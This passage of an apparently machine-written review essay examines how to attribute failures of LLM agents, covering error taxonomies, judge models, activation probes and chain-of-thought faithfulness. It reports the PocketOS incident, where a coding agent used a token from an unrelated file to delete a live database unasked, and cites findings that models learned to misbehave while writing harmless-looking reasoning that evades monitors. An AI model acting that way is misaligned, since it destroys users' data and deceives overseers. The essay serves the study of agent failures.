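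The agent's explanation gives arrival dates without expressing any doubt about them, which makes it more likely that the error was in its forecast. The reference policy also had a figure that the agent lacked, the 85% chance that a congested port will still be congested the following week, up to a limit of eight weeks. This is enough to justify air freight. Even without that figure, the agent could have guessed after five weeks of congestion that the problem might continue. If it also saw the expected arrival dates slip week after week and still trusted them, it was careless with the evidence.

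*STOCKTAKE* therefore gives good evidence that noticing disruptions did not separate the better models from the worse ones. It gives much weaker evidence that the models foresaw the consequences of their orders and chose badly anyway.

### When the facts determine the action

Forecasts matter less if the agent has explicit rules for what to do. Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations with such rules to test fast models that choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning. Each situation has a history, from which the model can read eight facts, and a numbered list of four rules. The model has to apply the first rule whose condition is true, or take a default action if none is. Four of the facts determine the answer, and the other four are distractions.

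One commercial model, JEV, answered separate questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, and it chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts. But when it had to work from the history, it chose the right action only 79.1% of the time. In about half of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule and skipped an earlier one that also fitted. In most of the others, it acted on one of the distracting facts.

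These are much clearer decision failures than those in *STOCKTAKE*, because the model could report every relevant fact and didn't have to predict anything. They resemble Qwen3-8B's attempts to move files that its prompt showed as locked. Adding JEV's own answers about the facts to its prompt raised its accuracy to 96.8%. Ordinary code that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6%.

Not every model has this problem. Google's Gemma-4-31B chose correctly from the history 99.1% of the time. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly 92.8% of the time. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its mistakes began with a misread fact.

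On a larger set of agent tasks, including household games and customer service, Li and colleagues found that the six most accurate systems made 73–85% of their errors after answering every factual question correctly. That range can't serve as an estimate of decision failures, because the questions did not cover everything the model needed to know and some of the actions counted as errors were good moves. GPT-6.1 had the highest share, at 85%, but a search through the possible continuations showed that its action was as good as the expected one in many of its errors after correct answers: 34% in ALFWorld, 64% in a navigation game and 96% in a cooking game.

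In ALFWorld, JEV often lacked a good intermediate goal, such as fetching the mug before looking for the sink. Its original accuracy was 71.6%. Giving JEV the facts a planner would need raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling it the next intermediate goal raised accuracy by 16.3 points. But in 37% of its original errors, JEV chose an action that did not pursue the right goal, even though it had named that goal and all the relevant facts when asked about them separately.

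## How to find out what an agent believed

Many of JEV's errors in ALFWorld look like decision failures because the model named the right goal and the relevant facts in answer to separate questions. That diagnosis assumes the model's answers match what it believed when it chose the action. Blaming a failure on observation, interpretation or forecasting requires a similar assumption, because each label depends on what the agent believed about the state of the task. Investigators have to infer beliefs because they can't observe them directly. In the table, "activations" are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

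| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | The facts and plans the agent put into words before it knew the outcome | It may leave out whatever actually drove the action |
| Answers to direct questions | What the model can work out about a particular fact from the same history | The question may prompt thinking that never happened during the run |
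| An explanation given afterwards | Leads to check against the record | The agent may produce a plausible story to fit a known outcome |
| Probes of activations | Information the model held but did not write down | The action may not have depended on that information |

### The PocketOS apology

An agent's explanation after the fact is the easiest evidence to get, and the deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026 produced a famous one. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and its founder, Crane, published a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a programming tool. While working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it found a mismatch in the login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting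 provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which erased the live database and its backups. The data has since been restored (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and called its reply "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent said it had "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only the staging environment. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether several environments shared the volume, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

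But the reply fits several diagnoses:

- The agent believed that the volume belonged only to staging. This would be an observation error if nothing it had read showed otherwise, and an interpretation error if something had.
- It knew that the volume also held live data but expected Railway to limit the deletion to staging. This would be a forecast error.
- It knew that it was unsure and sent the request anyway. This would be a decision failure.

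An agent in any of these positions could have written the same apology, because Crane's question implied a serious mistake and the agent could find the rules it had broken in its own instructions. Gizmodo noted that the apology's most quoted line, a profane order never to guess, was apparently an instruction the agent had received.

Parts of the apology are easy to check against a log of the run, which would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environments used the volume. With that log, the apology adds no evidence on those points. No log entry can confirm that the agent "guessed". What it wrote just before sending the request would be much better evidence of that than the apology, but Crane's post contains only the request and the apology.

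Many readers still took the apology as an account of the cause. A press report collected by the AI Incident Database concluded from it that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), blamed the agent for "misinterpreting a routine task", although neither Crane nor the agent had said it misunderstood the task. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful and warned that some of the details came from the chatbot.

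### Reasoning written before the action

Reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted can't have been made up to fit the outcome, and it may have helped cause the action. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) describes an agent's written reasoning as a persistent belief state that guides later decisions, and the file-lock experiment supports this. When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning between two histories, Qwen3-8B's moves followed the reasoning, not the history, so an investigator who read the reasoning could have predicted the model's next move fairly well.

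Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for gaps between reasoning and action in poker. The agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had to reason about each hand and then write their decision on a separate line before acting. Haiku's action contradicted that line in only 0.7% of cases. When a program instead looked for the decision in the free text by searching for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rate was 26.4%. Agents often mention options they go on to reject, and the program frequently mistook one of these for the decision. A careless reading of the reasoning can therefore suggest a knowing-doing gap that does not exist.

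The larger gap came earlier, between the reasoning and the stated decision. In a separate test, Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it would need to break even, the rule it was applying and its decision. A simulation supplied a better estimate of the chance of winning and a reference action. Haiku's decision differed from the reference in 731 cases, and it had filled in all four lines in 653 of them:

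- In 37.8%, its estimated chance of winning was off by more than 15 percentage points.
- In 33.4%, its estimate was reasonable, but its decision did not follow from its own rule.
- The remaining 28.8% were close calls.

In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7%. Under its rule, it should have raised, but it only matched the other player's bet because its hand seemed marginal. This looks like a decision failure, but the word "marginal" may show that the model did not believe its own estimate. Of these slips, 99.5% were on the cautious side, which fits either explanation.

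Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such slips from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and its actions matched the reference more often. This suggests that the written numbers were a better guide than whatever had overridden them, at least when judged against the reference, which is a simple rule and not perfect poker. The result does not show whether Haiku believed the numbers. The pattern also varies between models. Rule slips made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

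A model's written reasoning can be an incomplete guide to how it reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school maths problems often came with invalid derivations, especially on harder problems. The models had no reason to hide anything. According to the paper's review of earlier work, training can make the problem worse, because models penalised for bad reasoning learned to misbehave while writing harmless-looking text.

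*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation that produced the output, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to detect some particular behaviour. In one of the paper's tests, a monitor correctly identified cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

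Judge models can also accept incorrect analyses. The researchers gave three judge models some code, another model's analysis of its security flaws and the correct answer. Three models wrote the analyses, and the judges labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case, all three judges accepted an argument about a memory error that was technically impossible. These results show how well the judges spotted errors, not whether the analyses reflected the computations of the models that wrote them.

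Often the full reasoning is not available. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series and GPT-5.5 models. Li and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that a summary may leave out hesitation and changes of mind. This could make failures much harder to attribute correctly. For example, "The volume is probably staging, but I haven't checked" would point to a decision failure, but if it were summarized as "the volume is staging", it would point to a false belief.

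### Asking the agent

An investigator can fill such gaps by questioning the model directly. They can copy the prompt from just before the action, add a question such as "Does this volume hold live data?", and run the model on the copy. This resembles Endsley's method of freezing a task and questioning the operator, but it leaves the original run undisturbed. The investigator can also ask how confident the model is, which agents seldom write down unprompted. *STOCKTAKE*, for instance, measured what agents had noticed by the problems they chose to mention.

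Asking an agent about a fact shows what it can work out when its attention is on that fact, but it may not have considered the fact when it acted. Mouseli and Moayedi found that Qwen3-8B's answers about locks depended on different parts of the prompt than its commands did, so the answers were a poor guide to the commands.

Allowing the model to reason before it answers can increase the mismatch. Sobotka and colleagues questioned several commercial models about hidden facts in games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, gave much more accurate answers than models that had to answer immediately. If an agent acted without reasoning, letting it reason before it answers will tend to make it look better informed than it was. It is safer to question the agent under the conditions in which it acted.

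Direct answers are still informative. Sobotka and colleagues used a model's activations just before it acted to predict what it would say about a hidden fact, and this was easier than predicting the fact itself. The activations therefore already contained much of the information behind the answer when the model chose its action.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Probes use a model's activations, so the model doesn't have to put anything into words. To build a probe for file locks, for example, researchers would record the activations at many points in many runs, label each point with whether the file was actually locked, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. They would then test it on new runs. A linear probe, the most common kind, only takes a weighted sum of the activations, which limits how much computation it can do itself.

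Sobotka and colleagues used linear probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which played three games with hidden information:

- In a matrix game, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and a table gives the payoff for each combination. The opponent follows a hidden strategy, such as choosing action A 63% of the time.
- In a version of poker, each of three players holds one private card from a deck of 20.
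- In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

The probes read the model's activations from just before it chose an action. The researchers also asked the model about the same hidden fact, giving it the same history but no room to reason. They compared the two methods on five facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by switching alone), an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. The probes were more accurate on all except the secret word, for which an ordinary linear probe was impractical, so the researchers used a cruder method.

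This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on many games labelled with the truth, while the model had no such training in answering. A probe can learn to correct a consistent error that the model's own answers would repeat.

The researchers also use "internal belief" in an unusual sense, to mean the most accurate information that a linear probe can recover, whether or not the model acts on it. Suppose an agent's activations contain enough information to show that a file is locked, but the agent proceeds as though it were unlocked. A probe trained to predict the file's true state would output "locked", and an investigator might conclude that the agent knew. Although such probes are good at finding information that an agent failed to use, they are poor at identifying the false belief it acted on.

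Even by this generous definition, the models' beliefs became less reliable as the task got more complex. Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent was one of two types and tested whether a probe could identify which. When the types differed only in how often they chose each action, accuracy was above 75% with the larger models. It dropped below 65% when each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, which the model had to track separately. When the model had to derive each type's strategy from a table of payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. A more powerful probe showed the same decline, so the simplicity of the linear probe can't fully explain it.

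The beliefs also got worse as games went on. The researchers compared each change in the decoded belief with the change that Bayes' rule required. The correlation between the two fell by more than half within ten rounds in the matrix game and within three turns in the other games. The models increasingly under-reacted to new evidence. In Llama, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode and those in the middle the hardest. An agent on a task of several hundred steps might have similar trouble, though the games tested only short histories.

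Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the condition with payoff tables, even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode there. It may have relied directly on the opponent's past moves without working out the type. A probe may therefore fail to find a belief because the agent didn't need it.

### Present but perhaps unused

In the matrix games, the models usually failed to choose the best action given their decoded beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing it would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's play got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

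The 95% includes tiny gains, because the comparison was with the probabilities the model gave to both actions. A model that chose correctly with 98% probability would still have had something to gain. The researchers also drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action scores higher whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for example, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A only 4.2 or 4.4. Playing A there is clearly a decision failure, whatever the model believes about the opponent.

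Part of the cause was that Llama strongly favoured the action called "A", even when the researchers listed it second. Newer models had less trouble with these games. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

A standard objection to probes is that they show that a model's activations contain information, not that the model uses it. A probe might even compute the answer itself from raw facts in the activations. To test this second possibility, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the facts in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past moves, without using the model. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or the opponent's type. The probes did better, so Llama, the model used for this check, must have computed some of the information they detected.

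However, the simple predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, because counting the opponent's past moves gives a good estimate. The 95% figure is based on beliefs about this strategy, so the probe may have done much of the counting that the researchers credit to the model. They point out that the models also failed to act on their stated beliefs, which did not come from a probe.

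Li and colleagues found a similar problem with probes for code analysis. The probes detected very accurately whether a model's reasoning had covered a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability, but a classifier given only the text of the reasoning did about as well.

Changing the activations is a more direct test of whether a model uses the information. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief, for example that an opponent held a stronger card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. The choices did so in around 70% of trials in the matrix game, but only about 50% for gpt-oss in poker, where about 50% would be expected by chance in either game. Li and colleagues instead removed the information their probe had found about vulnerabilities. This changed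 the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed something at random. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

These effects are weak, perhaps because the model holds the decoded belief but uses it poorly, or because its choice depends on some other representation that the probe captures only in part. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a failure to turn available information into good actions, which is reasonable if the aim is to build better models. Failure attribution, however, requires separate labels. An agent that acts against its own belief makes a decision failure, but if its action follows from a false belief elsewhere in its activations, it may have made an interpretation error, even though a probe could find the truth.

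## Finding the cause by reading recorded runs

Most investigations of a failed run begin with a person or a judge model reading the trajectory. The reader picks the decisive step and labels the mistake from a fixed list. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends working from trajectories, partly because any agent can produce one. It also lists finding the root cause of a failure in a long trajectory as an open problem in the field.

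### How an error taxonomy is made

Researchers often build the list of labels, or error taxonomy, from the runs themselves. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, made one from the failed runs of agents that served shop customers, diagnosed faults in cloud services or researched questions on the web. Three annotators read the runs step by step and wrote a short description wherever the agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome. They merged similar descriptions into categories, kept reading until they found no new kinds of failure, and then finalized the definitions. In each run, they chose the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover and assigned it exactly one of nine categories.

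Across 170 runs, the most common category was "misinterpretation of tool output", at about 31%. This is close to an interpretation error, though it probably also includes misread figures. About 24% of the runs failed because the agent departed from an instruction or a correct plan, which mostly resembles a decision failure. About another quarter fell into four categories whose causes lie at least partly outside the agent: the user left something out, no tool existed for the job, a safety filter or access restriction blocked the agent, or the system broke down.

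None of the nine categories covers a wrong forecast. If an agent understood everything it had read but expected the wrong result from a command, annotators had to put the failure in another category. These shares therefore can't show how common forecast errors are.

Other taxonomies fit the four kinds of failure less well. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 "failure modes" based on a study of seven systems in which several agents work together. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) divides the failures in about 10,000 runs by seven models into three groups. *AgentDebug* sorts errors by the part of the agent in which they arise. The table shows the nearest match for their main categories.

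| Taxonomy | Category | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Loss of conversation history | Observation error if the facts had left the prompt, otherwise interpretation error |
| MAST | Incorrect verification (approving a wrong result) | Usually interpretation error |
| MAST | Mismatch between reasoning and action | Decision failure |
| MAST | Step repetition, task derailment, premature termination | No match; any of the four could cause them |
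| TRACE | Monitoring failures | Observation or interpretation error |
| TRACE | Outcome evaluation failures | Interpretation error |
| TRACE | Action–plan failures | Forecast error or decision failure |
| AgentDebug | Memory, reflection | Observation or interpretation error |
| AgentDebug | Planning, action | Forecast error or decision failure |
| AgentDebug | System | No match; the fault lies outside the model |

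MAST's categories match the four kinds only loosely because many of them describe behaviour that a reader can see in the log, while the four kinds depend on what the agent believed. An agent that sends the same query five times may have missed the answer, misunderstood it or expected a different answer next time. Repeating the query may also be the right thing to do, for example when checking whether a server has recovered.

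Categories can also overlap within one taxonomy. *TRAIL* (2025) contains 841 labelled errors from 148 runs. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), two of TRAIL's categories, one under planning and the other under reasoning, describe the same failure. In one run, a model skipped a planned search and answered from its own knowledge, and the annotators gave this both labels. Comparisons of planning and reasoning errors in such data therefore depend partly on which label the annotators chose.

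One practical remedy is to let readers leave the cause undecided. The taxonomy in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes an "unresolved" label for runs where the stored record isn't enough to tell which of several possible causes is the right one.

### Who&When and the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judge models can attribute failures. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Each failure has a label naming the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive mistake.

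They define that step with a thought experiment. Take a mistake by agent *i* at step *t*. Keep everything before it, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. The mistake is decisive if the changed run succeeds. If *C* is the set of all decisive mistakes in the run, the label is the earliest one:

(*i*\*, *t*\*) = the pair in *C* with the smallest *t*

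The three expert annotators had to judge from the recorded runs what would have happened. They spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. When they voted on one another's uncertain cases, they disagreed on 9% to 50% of them, depending on the pair. They then discussed these cases until everyone agreed, so the finished dataset gives one answer for each run.

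The best judging method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not reliable enough to be useful.

### Choosing among several mistakes

Taken literally, the Who&When definition always makes the first mistake in a run the decisive one, even if the agent repaired it two steps later. This is because correcting the first mistake always leads to success if every later action is also correct and the task was possible.

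Agents repair most of their mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs, and they found 381, or seven to eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the one decisive error in each run. Another 31% lasted until the end of the run, and 7% went unrepaired but affected nothing, such as a miscount that no later step used.

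Later researchers therefore changed the rule for choosing which error to label. Barke and colleagues label the first failure that the agent does not recover from. In one Who&When run, the labeled error was made by the web-browsing agent, but the coordinating agent got around it by giving the job to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. *EgoUseBench* (2026) similarly labels the earliest uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

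*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a good reason to prefer early steps when looking for the cause. An early error changes the evidence and options available later, so later errors may only be symptoms of it. But Qi and colleagues argue that the earliest remaining candidate is not always the cause. For example, an agent may waste half its steps on a detour and then submit a wrong order. The detour is the cause only if the lost time plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the wrong order.

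Judge models get these rules from their instructions. In one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake, so its verdict can't reflect whether the agent later repaired the mistake. The *AgentRx* judge has to pick the first step with enough evidence to explain the failure. Before comparing the two approaches, Barke and colleagues changed the Who&When prompt so that the judge had to name the first unrecoverable step. Without that change, two judges could have named different steps even if they interpreted the run the same way.

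The rule a judge follows can change the kind of error it reports as well as the step. Suppose the agent in the deleted-folder example mistakes the live `orders` disk for an old copy at step 10 and realises its mistake at step 20. At step 30 it runs the deletion command, expecting it to stop where the disk begins. A judge told to find the first mistake will report the interpretation error at step 10, while one told to ignore repaired mistakes will report the forecast error at step 30. A preference for early steps also tends to favour observation and interpretation errors, since an agent usually reads and interprets before it acts. *MindTopo*'s fixed order of categories has the same effect.

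### How reliable the labels are

People who work from the same definitions usually agree well. Researchers report these values of kappa, a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect agreement:

- 0.91 for the decisive step in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 in programming runs averaging 120 steps (Qi and colleagues)
- 0.89 for the *AgentRx* labels, from 30 runs that three people labelled independently
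- 0.88 for the MAST categories, and 0.77 between the experts and a judge model
- 0.73 for the decisive step in another set of programming runs, from *CodeTracer* (2026)

These figures show that trained readers apply a rule consistently, but readers who share a rule and know the outcome can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the chosen step caused the failure.

Judge models have improved a great deal since 2025 but are still much less reliable on long runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The models correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. The scores on the longer runs are consistent with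 a test set of only 28 runs, which would mean the models differ by a few runs.

The cause of failure is even harder to find in very long runs. Qi and colleagues gave failed runs to seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, without telling them the correct outcome. The models found the decisive step in 42% to 53% of the customer-service runs but in only 7% to 17% of the programming runs.

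Both research groups tried to help the judge by making it check claims against evidence. *TRAJDEBUG* accepts a suspected error only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and the text that contradicts it. It then tracks whether the agent repaired the error before choosing which step to blame. This raised accuracy on the programming runs to 24%, but on the customer-service runs it did no better than asking the best model directly.

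*AgentRx* creates checks specific to each run. For example, when a shop agent tells a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, a check recounts them from the tool's output. With these checks, the judge's accuracy in identifying the decisive step rose from 30% to 43% in Barke and colleagues' customer-service runs, with smaller gains elsewhere. The improvement did not carry over well to other data. In Qi and colleagues' tests, *AgentRx* averaged 23% over seven sets of runs, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro asked directly.

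Finding the right category is also hard. The best versions of *AgentRx* chose the annotators' category in 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the setting. In the customer-service runs, the annotators attributed 13 of 39 failures to an incomplete request from the user, making it the most common cause. The judge, working with its checks and a list of questions about each category, never identified this cause, although it recognised every misinterpretation of tool output. Because some of the errors are systematic like this, they would not cancel out if such a judge labelled thousands of runs, and the resulting chart could omit the main cause.

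### When several answers are reasonable

Some disagreement may be about what the agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) argues that one failure can have several reasonable attributions. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they did something else. Another analyst thinks it is fine to start by writing code, and so blames a different step.

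In and colleagues built MP-Bench from 289 recorded runs. Three experts independently judged whether each step was a cause of the failure. For each step they blamed, they explained why and described what the agent should have done instead. They had no guidance on which strategy was correct, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. The team kept these disagreements and ranked the steps by how many experts had blamed them, so that developers can start with the steps that all three experts blamed.

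In and colleagues also tested judge models by sampling several answers from each. The answers covered many of the experts' different views, and the models' reasons were close to the experts'. They conclude that judges had looked poor mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability.

The evidence for their first claim is good, at least for open-ended research tasks, which make up MP-Bench. This evidence applies less to tasks with explicit rules. A shop's written policy settles much of what an agent should have done, which probably helps explain why annotators agreed so closely on customer-service runs (kappa 0.91). The annotation tasks also differed. Experts who may blame any number of steps have more opportunities to disagree than experts who must choose one.

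Their explanation of the judges' poor scores is less convincing. A judge will score higher if it gives several answers and the test accepts several, even if it understands the runs no better. The newer models in Zheng and colleagues' study also did much better than the 2025 models on labels that still allow only one answer. The two studies did not use identical test sets, but the size of the gain suggests that weak models were a large part of the original problem.

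Readers who disagree about strategy can also disagree about the kind of failure. Suppose an agent writes code without searching the web first. A reader who thinks it should have searched would call this a decision failure, while one who accepts the choice may find the first fault later, where the agent misread the program's output.

### High scores without checking the run

A good score on these benchmarks does not prove that a judge compared the steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) tested whether simple programs could find the labelled step from superficial clues. It began with Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers planted an error at a known step.

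Their simplest program looked at the words of one step at a time, so it could not detect, for example, that an agent called a book ready to be placed when an earlier step had failed to find it. Yet it picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of a text game, and in 95% of 3,276 runs by another system. In the text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so an even simpler rule, picking the last step with any reasoning, was correct 99.7% of the time.

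GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56% to 59% without training on these labels. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored nearly 100%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without changing the error itself. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, so those models had learned to rely on where the text stopped. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

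The three untrained judges had a different weakness. They judged a run largely by what the agent had written about it, much like the judges of computer-use agents in *OSReward*. Their scores fell by 42 to 46 points when Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning from the log.

Planted errors also differ from errors that agents make on their own. On a benchmark called AFTraj, a program that read only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The program found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted and 55% of the natural. A test set with a different mix of planted and natural errors would have put either the program or GPT-4.1 clearly ahead.

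The scoring method can be just as misleading. In the Aegis benchmark, which is unrelated to Song and colleagues' paper, the judge has to name every agent at fault. A program that always blamed all the agents scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. When only the exact set of agents at fault counted, the program scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

These results also give a reason for caution about Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that models hold more information about the faulty step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of seven small models as the models read Who&When runs. On the shorter runs, the probes found the faulty step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the models' own best answers were right in 11% to 24%. But, as in Sobotka and colleagues' comparison, only the probes had learned from labelled examples,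 so they may have picked up surface features that labelled steps share. Xu and Gao did not test the original Who&When for such clues.

### The same errors in successful runs

A label may be accurate and still not explain why a run failed. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs, some successful and some failed, in which agents tried to diagnose computer outages. Agents using the model Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of their successful runs, so repetition alone is unlikely to have caused their failures.

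The category that best separated failed runs from successful ones was incorrect verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives its frequency for the same three models:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification appears in nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs, but also in half of its successful ones, so someone who read only the failures might conclude that it caused nearly all of them. Sebin and colleagues call it the most prominent "fatal" flaw in one passage and list it among the recoverable flaws in another.

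The definition may also account for part of the difference. An agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has usually approved it first, so the label "incorrect verification" adds little to the fact that the answer was wrong and doesn't explain why the agent approved it.

*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) draws a graph of the errors in a run and how they led to one another, instead of choosing a single cause. The largest groups among its 391 labelled errors are planning (19.7%) and combining evidence (18.4%), so no one type dominates. A graph preserves more information than one label, but each arrow is still a reader's judgement that one error led to another.

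### The precedent in aviation and anaesthesia

Safety researchers sorted human errors this way long before language models existed. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Jones and Endsley applied Endsley's three levels to reports that pilots and air traffic controllers had submitted to a US safety database. Schulz and colleagues later did the same with 200 reports from anaesthesia and intensive care, and found situation awareness errors in 81.5% of them.

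| Level | Aviation: share of errors | Anaesthesia: share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Comprehension | 20.3% | 31.5% |
| Projection | 3.4% | 12.0% |

The aviation figures suggest that people rarely make mistakes in understanding or predicting once they have the facts. The largest single group of errors, about 35% of the total, was failing to monitor or observe available information. But perception accounts for less than half of the errors in anaesthesia, so the pattern doesn't hold in every field. It also depends on which reports the researchers chose. Jones and Endsley searched the database for the term "situational awareness", so they studied incidents that someone had already described in those words.

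Projection errors may also be undercounted, for much the same reason as forecast errors in agents. A pilot who missed a warning light can report it later, but a wrong expectation may leave no evidence, especially if the pilot never put it into words. And when an early misreading leads to a bad prediction, an analyst looking for the origin of the problem will record the misreading rather than the prediction.

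### Does the label explain anything?

*Human Factors and Folk Models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argues that concepts like complacency and situation awareness are poor explanations because they replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. If the only evidence that a crew lost situation awareness is that it flew into a hill, the phrase just renames the accident. The explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any accident could count as evidence for it.

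Dekker later argued that investigators judge a crew with hindsight, because after an accident they know which of the many signals mattered. When they say that the crew lost situation awareness, they are comparing what the crew knew then with what they know now. This can distract them from the more useful question of why the crew's actions made sense to the crew at the time.

Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness: Operationally Necessary and Scientifically Grounded* (2015) that researchers can use the freeze-and-question method to measure situation awareness before anyone knows the outcome, and that these measurements help predict performance. Endsley also argued that when investigators find that someone lacked awareness, they should go on to examine displays, workload and training instead of stopping there and blaming the operator.

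The reply works well for the simulator but less well for incident reports, including those in Endsley's own study with Jones. Analysts couldn't pause those flights to question the pilots, so they had to use accounts written afterwards to infer what the crew had perceived.

Agent logs give investigators better evidence. If a log records exactly what the harness sent to the model, they can check whether a fact had reached the agent by step 30 without relying on anyone's memory. They can therefore disprove a false claim that the agent never received a fact, which answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint for many observation errors. The log needs to contain the model's actual input, because a log of the tool's full output would not show that the listing was truncated in the first version of the deleted-folder example.

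The objection still applies when the label describes what the agent believed. A complete log shows that the word `orders` was in the prompt, but it may not show what the agent took it to mean. If the deletion is the only evidence for "the agent misunderstood the state", then that label redescribes the deletion without explaining it.

Hindsight is also a problem for people who read agent logs. The annotators in these studies knew that the runs had failed. A reader who knows that a disk held live orders will spot the one line among several thousand that shows this, and may call it obvious. That reader is likely to label a reasonable conclusion as an interpretation error, or a reasonable gamble as a decision failure.

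With a complete log, an investigator can reduce this bias by cutting the log off at the step being judged. *AgentRx* can write the checks for each step using only the run up to that step. The best accuracy with these checks was about the same as with checks based on the whole run in three of four settings, and higher in the fourth. However, the final judge still reads the entire run and knows that it failed. AFTraj goes further by showing the judge one turn at a time and asking after each whether a failure has already occurred.

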